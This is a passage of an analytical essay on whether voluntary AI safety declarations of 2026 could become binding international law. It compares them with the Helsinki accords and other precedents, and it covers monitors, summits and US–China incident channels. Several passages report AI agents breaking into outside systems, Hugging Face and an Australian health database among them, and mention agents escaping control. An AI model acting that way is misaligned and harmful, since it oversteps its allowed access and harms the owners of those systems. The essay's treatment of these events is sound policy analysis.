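The declaration gained support quickly. On 23 November President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He called it the Paris Call, a name that also appears in the title of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets. If governments wrote that condition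 into law, the declaration would become binding in practice on any developer that wanted to sell in their markets. When Macron proposed the condition, the signatories had not agreed to it.

Macron was addressing an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN jointly hosted in Bridgetown. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computing chips that poorer countries could share. These requests for money and equipment would not need a binding rule.

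UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the plan that could lead to a binding agreement. He asked governments to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight (Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026). Speaking to reporters at the close of the summit, he described the call from Bridgetown more modestly, as one to begin discussions. He did not say that the framework should be binding, and "principles-based" suggests that it might not be. He was due to leave office five weeks later, so his successor would have to pursue it. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the Call for Control (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*), which is evidence that the new texts influence one another but not that any of them is close to becoming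 law.

The other two texts are mainly for companies. In September, a group of American technology executives agreed at a meeting with Trump to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. By early December, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Google accepted these principles but had not been among the first to sign in Paris. A company that can choose among several voluntary texts can sign the least demanding one and still say it has made a commitment.

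### Is domestic law faster?

AI norms have so far become binding faster in domestic and EU law than in treaties. The OECD adopted its revised definition three years ago. The definition was in force in the AI Act nine months later, but the Council of Europe convention that also contains it is still not in force. California's law took effect about 19 months after the Seoul summit, while no treaty has made the summit's commitments binding.

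Ratification, rather than negotiation, has slowed the treaty. Negotiators took about two years to agree on the convention's text, while the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. But once the EU's institutions had adopted the Act, it took effect on a fixed date and bound companies in all 27 member states directly, whereas each government still has to ratify the convention.

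The EU is an unusual case, however, because its power to legislate for 27 countries comes from treaties that its members ratified long ago. The AI Act could just as accurately be called international law that passed quickly because the institutions already existed. Without the Act, only a few purely domestic examples remain. Most of them are American, and one lasted 15 months.

The comparison also provides little evidence about whether soft law caused the speed, because governments that want to regulate AI at home can do so without a declaration. China adopted binding rules on generative AI in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and Pasqua finds them broadly consistent with some international principles but driven mainly by national priorities.

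A single legislature with jurisdiction over leading frontier AI developers may accomplish more than a widely signed treaty. California's SB 53 already applies to several of these developers because they have their headquarters in the state. Under the Council of Europe's convention, each party would still decide for itself what the companies had to do, even if four more governments ratified it.

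## Whether AI commitments have the conditions that earlier cases had

California can bind several leading AI companies because they have their headquarters there. A treaty, or matching laws in many countries, would need more help. Earlier non-binding texts had advantages such as outside monitors, a powerful sponsor or a disaster that prompted action, though none had them all. For example, outside monitors played no part in the space treaty, and governments agreed on the bribery treaty without a disaster. AI commitments could therefore still become law if a condition is missing, but the gap suggests where the effort might fail.

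### Promises that outsiders can quote

Monitors need a promise specific enough to show clearly when someone has broken it. The Seoul commitments contain one. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. By the end of that year, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks. Twenty had signed the commitments, so by that count eight had missed the deadline by about ten months.

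It is harder to catch anyone breaking the other promises. The Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models, for example, lets each company set its own thresholds. In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which the Government of the Netherlands published, developers agree to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never allowed such an evaluation could say it was following its existing practice. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk.

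The Helsinki promises on families and travel also concerned particular people, who knew when officials had broken a promise. If an AI company skips a safety test, its customers won't notice. The people most likely to know are its employees, who often own shares in the company and have signed confidentiality agreements.

### Who monitors AI companies

The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, runs a public tracker of the Seoul commitments and records changes that companies make to their safety policies. In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. xAI missed the deadline, the Midas Project publicised the lapse, and xAI published the final version that August.

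The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that lobbies governments, also publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give companies letter grades. For the July 2025 edition, they graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute released another edition in summer 2026. After the UN meetings that September, its co-founder welcomed leaders' calls for coordination but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

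Gray Swan, a security company, tests AI models directly by running public contests in which people try to make them break their rules. The contests show that people outside a company can test some of its models' behaviour, and a future rule could refer to such a test. But a successful attack does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because companies did not promise in the Seoul text that their models would resist every attempt.

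Other monitors have official powers or inside knowledge. Lawmakers write to companies and can call their executives to hearings. Litigants can demand documents, as Musk did in a lawsuit against OpenAI that made years of internal emails public. Employees sometimes speak out when they leave.

The most systematic check on company promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. It scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

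The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero on that commitment may still have protected its models and had good reasons not to describe how. Some of the 16 companies, such as Adobe and Palantir, also had less to report because they do not build frontier models. The scores are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can verify than of how well companies behaved.

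Companies have sometimes changed their behavior after an apparent breach was exposed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without the safety report it normally published with a major model. In April, *Fortune* and other outlets pointed out that this seemed to break promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul. Google published a six-page report on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and a fuller one later that month. That August, sixty British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments, an accusation the company denied.

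Google had called the release experimental and said it would publish a report later, so the criticism may only have sped up publication. In the xAI case too, critics got a company to publish a document it had already agreed to publish. There is much less evidence that exposure has made a company delay or withdraw a model.

### How these monitors compare with the Helsinki groups

The monitors in Moscow heard from people whose rights the state had violated, but they could not see the state's files. AI monitors, by contrast, can read every published framework in a few days and test any released model for the price of an account, but they rarely hear from anyone who has seen a promise broken. They also cannot test models that companies use internally before release. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was outside the company and had every reason to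 investigate. If agents had caused similar trouble on OpenAI's own servers, outsiders might never have learned of it.

People who monitor AI companies in democracies take far smaller risks than Soviet Helsinki monitors did. Yuri Orlov spent seven years in a labour camp, while most critics of AI companies risk, at worst, legal expenses or lost money. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and several other nonprofits for records, including information about their funding. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers then refused to cover the group. Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI risked losing valuable shares unless they agreed not to criticise it. The company apologised and dropped those terms within about a week after Kelsey Piper reported on them in *Vox*. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic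 risks, although its main protections cover only staff whose job is to manage such risks.

These protections do not apply in China. A Chinese citizen who founded an independent group to expose a leading Chinese AI company would take a much greater risk than Johnston did, and foreign monitors who grade Chinese companies depend mostly on what those companies publish. A treaty that relied on this kind of monitoring would therefore expose American companies to more scrutiny than Chinese ones, which gives American officials a reason to distrust it.

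The Helsinki groups had foreign backing from the US Helsinki Commission, which repeated their complaints. No government regularly does this for AI monitors, but foreign governments can raise cases themselves. On the day the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The European Commission can also fine companies that break the AI Act, so an American campaigner whose own government will not act can take evidence there. This gives it powers over American companies that no western government had over the Soviet police.

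### What nobody outside can check

It is easy to check whether a company has met a duty to publish, but hard to check whether it has kept a promise of restraint, especially about a model it hasn't released. Nobody can inspect a training run the way a customs officer inspects a shipment of chemicals. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a frontier model or serving customers.

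The difficulty of checking compliance matters most between governments. A company that suspects a competitor of cutting corners may be able to find out by hiring some of its staff. The United States has no such easy way to learn what a Chinese laboratory is training, and China is unlikely to accept American inspectors unless it can inspect American laboratories in return.

### Meetings without a review

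Governments and companies have met at AI summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi since 2023. None of these summits reviewed earlier promises as the Belgrade meeting did, and the hosts changed the theme instead. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the 2025 Paris summit, but nonprofits did most of the reporting on which companies missed the deadline.

The newer arrangements leave the same gap. The Paris Declaration of 2026 schedules no meeting to review how well its signatories have kept it. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as Brookings recounts, and plans another in New York in 2027. Governments can exchange views there, but they have not made a common set of promises for it to review. Britain wants to take AI norms to the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, when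 Britain holds the presidency in 2027 (Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026)).

Of all the missing conditions, this would be the cheapest to supply. The Final Act set up the Belgrade meeting in a few lines.

### The United States and China

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all the most capable models, so both countries are critical states for any rule meant to limit what such models can do. A ban that covered neither would leave most of the danger in place.

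On 23 September 2026 France, which then held the presidency of the UN Security Council, convened ministers to discuss frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned at the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

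This was settled American policy. The United States had rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control" (New India Abroad, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*). President Trump says that regulation would help China overtake the United States, and that the country that leads in AI "wins".

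China's government is more supportive of international rules, at least in public. Xi Jinping said beside Trump at the White House on 24 September that AI must always remain under human control. In July, China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major western democracy (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that governments must not use safety measures to deny others technology.

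China therefore wants international governance that widens access to AI, and objects to safety measures that would stop it from catching up. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown and for keeping American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Chinese foreign ministry accused such critics of "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A similar disagreement over which rules to write has prevented a treaty on cyberspace.

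The two governments have nevertheless agreed on one modest arrangement. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a communication channel for incidents.

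China confirmed the agreement the next day in nearly the same words, but its statement refers to "AI" where the American one refers to "SI", short for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House had said that the two leaders agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Bessent said the governments also expected to share methods for testing models at their next meeting, in Shenzhen (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), a discussion held after the summit, covers AI safety and trade.

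Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the United States and China don't need to trust each other to set up a notification system, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to start with one, but such channels have a poor record. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the channel will reduce competition. Lim and Kok also note that companies have no part in it, which is an important gap because a company will usually learn of an incident before its government does.

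Of all the AI commitments, the one on reporting incidents most resembles a text that became a treaty, the guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. It probably shares that treaty's weakness, because the country where an incident happens will decide whether to report it.

### How far AI norms are from a third of states

A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64 countries. The Call for Control began with 20, or about 10%, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a 21st the next day. Adding the first signatories of the Paris Declaration raises the total at launch to only 24, or about 12%.

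By contrast, the less demanding New Delhi declaration had the support of about 45% of UN members, including the United States and China. Attention to AI is even more widespread. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, whereas only five delegations had done so four years earlier.

By Finnemore and Sikkink's measure, the norm that governments should cooperate on AI has passed its tipping point, but the norm that an independent party must test frontier models before release is far from it. The small number of states behind the Call is not a serious obstacle in itself, since the landmine campaign also started with fewer than a third of states. The absence of critical states is a bigger obstacle. Neither the United States nor China signed either text at its launch, although Bessent took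 part in the Paris meeting.

### Who could attach conditions

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to the western loans that Soviet bloc governments needed. According to Roytburg, Xi's main requests in September included looser American controls on these chips. The United States could offer more chips in return for being allowed to see Chinese safety tests, for example. But it maintains the controls to protect its lead, and a president who traded that lead for a safety promise would have to defend the deal against objections in Congress. Even Amodei, who wants China's cooperation on pacing AI, wants to keep the controls.

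Other countries have less that they could withhold from the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration, but it is hard to imagine a NATO member cutting off American chip supplies over a safety test. Denying companies access to a large market, as Macron has proposed, is more realistic, and the EU already does something like it through the AI Act. But this pressure works on companies and would not by itself persuade the White House to negotiate a treaty.

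### Companies that ask for rules

At the Security Council, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked governments for shared rules. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and later a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

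Both men have a commercial interest in such rules. Their companies sell closed models and can afford extensive testing, which smaller competitors may not be able to afford. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that concentrated control of AI was a greater danger than powerful AI. He said that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on closed American models kept the company from using those models to defend itself, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

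Self-interested sponsors still deserve to be taken seriously, since self-interest also drove American exporters to seek a bribery treaty. But the exporters had their government's support, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the Security Council for something that the White House rejects, and American technology companies disagree among themselves. The governments that sponsor the current texts, mainly Norway, Finland and France, are in a position closer to Canada's in the landmine case. They can organise a coalition but can offer the critical states little for joining it.

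### A shock without a draft

The declarations of late 2026 followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. The Call for Control cites such break-ins as one of its reasons. These incidents were a shock of sorts, and governments responded quickly, but with more soft law, as they did after the Bhopal leak.

The 2026 incidents were also much less frightening than Chernobyl. A break-in at a technology company is less visible to the public than a burning reactor, and a government can blame it on one company's mistakes. A worse incident might change that. If governments then wanted a treaty, how quickly they could agree on one would depend, as it did after Chernobyl, on how much they had already drafted.

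Governments have parts of a common system for reporting AI incidents. The OECD published a shared reporting framework in 2025, and both the EU's AI Act and California's law require companies to report serious incidents. G7 leaders discussed sharing such reports in June 2026, according to Brookings. But the signatories of the Paris Declaration have so far said only that they see value in aligning how they classify incidents. Until they do so, one government may treat as an emergency what another considers a minor malfunction, and the parties to a treaty would have to settle the disagreement during a crisis.

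### Slow treaties and fast technology

The five UN and OECD texts that became treaties took two to 18 years to do so, with a median of three. Even three years is a long time in AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would grow about 35-fold in three years.

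The technical details in a declaration would go out of date fastest. Suppose that a declaration covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and governments turn it into a treaty three years later. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, by the time the treaty was ready developers could match a model trained at the threshold with roughly a twenty-third of the computing, and the treaty would miss a model that its drafters had meant to cover.

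General rules last longer. The Outer Space Treaty has survived nearly sixty years of new technology, partly because a ban on claiming the moon doesn't depend on rocket technology. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons is similarly general, and governments would give up little by accepting it because a treaty already prohibits such weapons. A treaty could also leave details to a list that its members update, although the Rotterdam Convention's members have found theirs difficult to update.

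### Is the comparison sound?

Some objections apply to the whole comparison. Helsinki's monitors confronted a ruling party that had claimed to protect its people's rights and could not be voted out. An AI company is much smaller and changes more easily. It can rewrite its safety framework on its own, as Anthropic did in February 2026, whereas the Soviet government needed the consent of 34 other states to amend the Final Act. An AI company can also go bankrupt, and it may lose its customers to a competitor that promised nothing.

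Yet these differences also make companies easier to influence. Unlike the Politburo, a company depends on customers, investors and staff who can leave at short notice. Soviet leaders gave in to outside pressure only after years of economic trouble, while Google produced a missing report within weeks. In many countries, a company that advertises a safety practice and doesn't follow it may break consumer protection law, so a corporate promise can have legal consequences that the Final Act never had.

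Fear of falling behind is a more serious problem for the analogy. Releasing Orlov did not weaken the Soviet Union relative to the United States, but a government that halts a dangerous AI project may well believe it is giving its rival an advantage. Trump and Amodei both argue this way about China, although they draw different conclusions. In this respect, the autonomous weapons talks are a closer precedent than Helsinki.

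Defenders of the analogy can reply that rivals also feared losing business in the case of the bribery treaty. Some rivals might want a common rule. To take an invented example, suppose that safety tests delay a new model by two months, which costs a company $100 million if its competitor releases on time but only $10 million if both wait. If a company's own country already requires the tests, a treaty that bound its competitor too would save it $90 million, so it would have a good reason to lobby for one.

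The competitor would have the opposite reason, and the regulated company might find it cheaper to get rid of the rule at home, as European businesses tried to do with due diligence laws. The argument from self-interest therefore works best where domestic rules are hard to repeal and regulated companies have influence over the governments that matter. Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to rules in California and the EU, but Congress could override California's law. Neither company has persuaded the White House to seek a treaty.

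States have a similar mixture of motives. Neither the United States nor China wants the other's AI agents to escape and attack its power grid, so each benefits from a rule that makes the other report such an escape. But if a rule slows AI development, the country that is ahead may fear losing its lead, the one behind may fear never catching up, and each would need to verify that the other had slowed down. Rules on incident reporting and published test results therefore resemble the successful precedents much more closely than limits on what developers may build.

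| Condition | Earlier example | AI commitments in December 2026 | How close? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotable text | Helsinki promises on families and travel | Clear duties to publish, vague limits on risk | Partly |
| Monitors | Moscow Helsinki Group | Several, safe in democracies but without access to unreleased models | Mostly, except in China |
| Review meetings | Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna | Frequent summits that do not examine earlier promises | Barely |
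| Linkage | West German credit for East Germany | Chips and market access could serve, but only the EU makes much use of them for safety | Barely |
| Critical states | The United States and Soviet Union on outer space | The United States rejects global governance, and China wants different rules | Only for incident alerts |
| Interested sponsor | The United States on bribery | Some leading companies and middle-sized states, but no great power | Partly |
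| Shock | Chernobyl | Break-ins by AI agents, with no draft treaty ready | Partly |
| Observable compliance | Lists of hazardous chemicals | Outsiders can check publications and released models, but not internal development | Partly |
| Time | Two to 18 years from text to treaty | Capabilities change greatly within three years | Worse than before |
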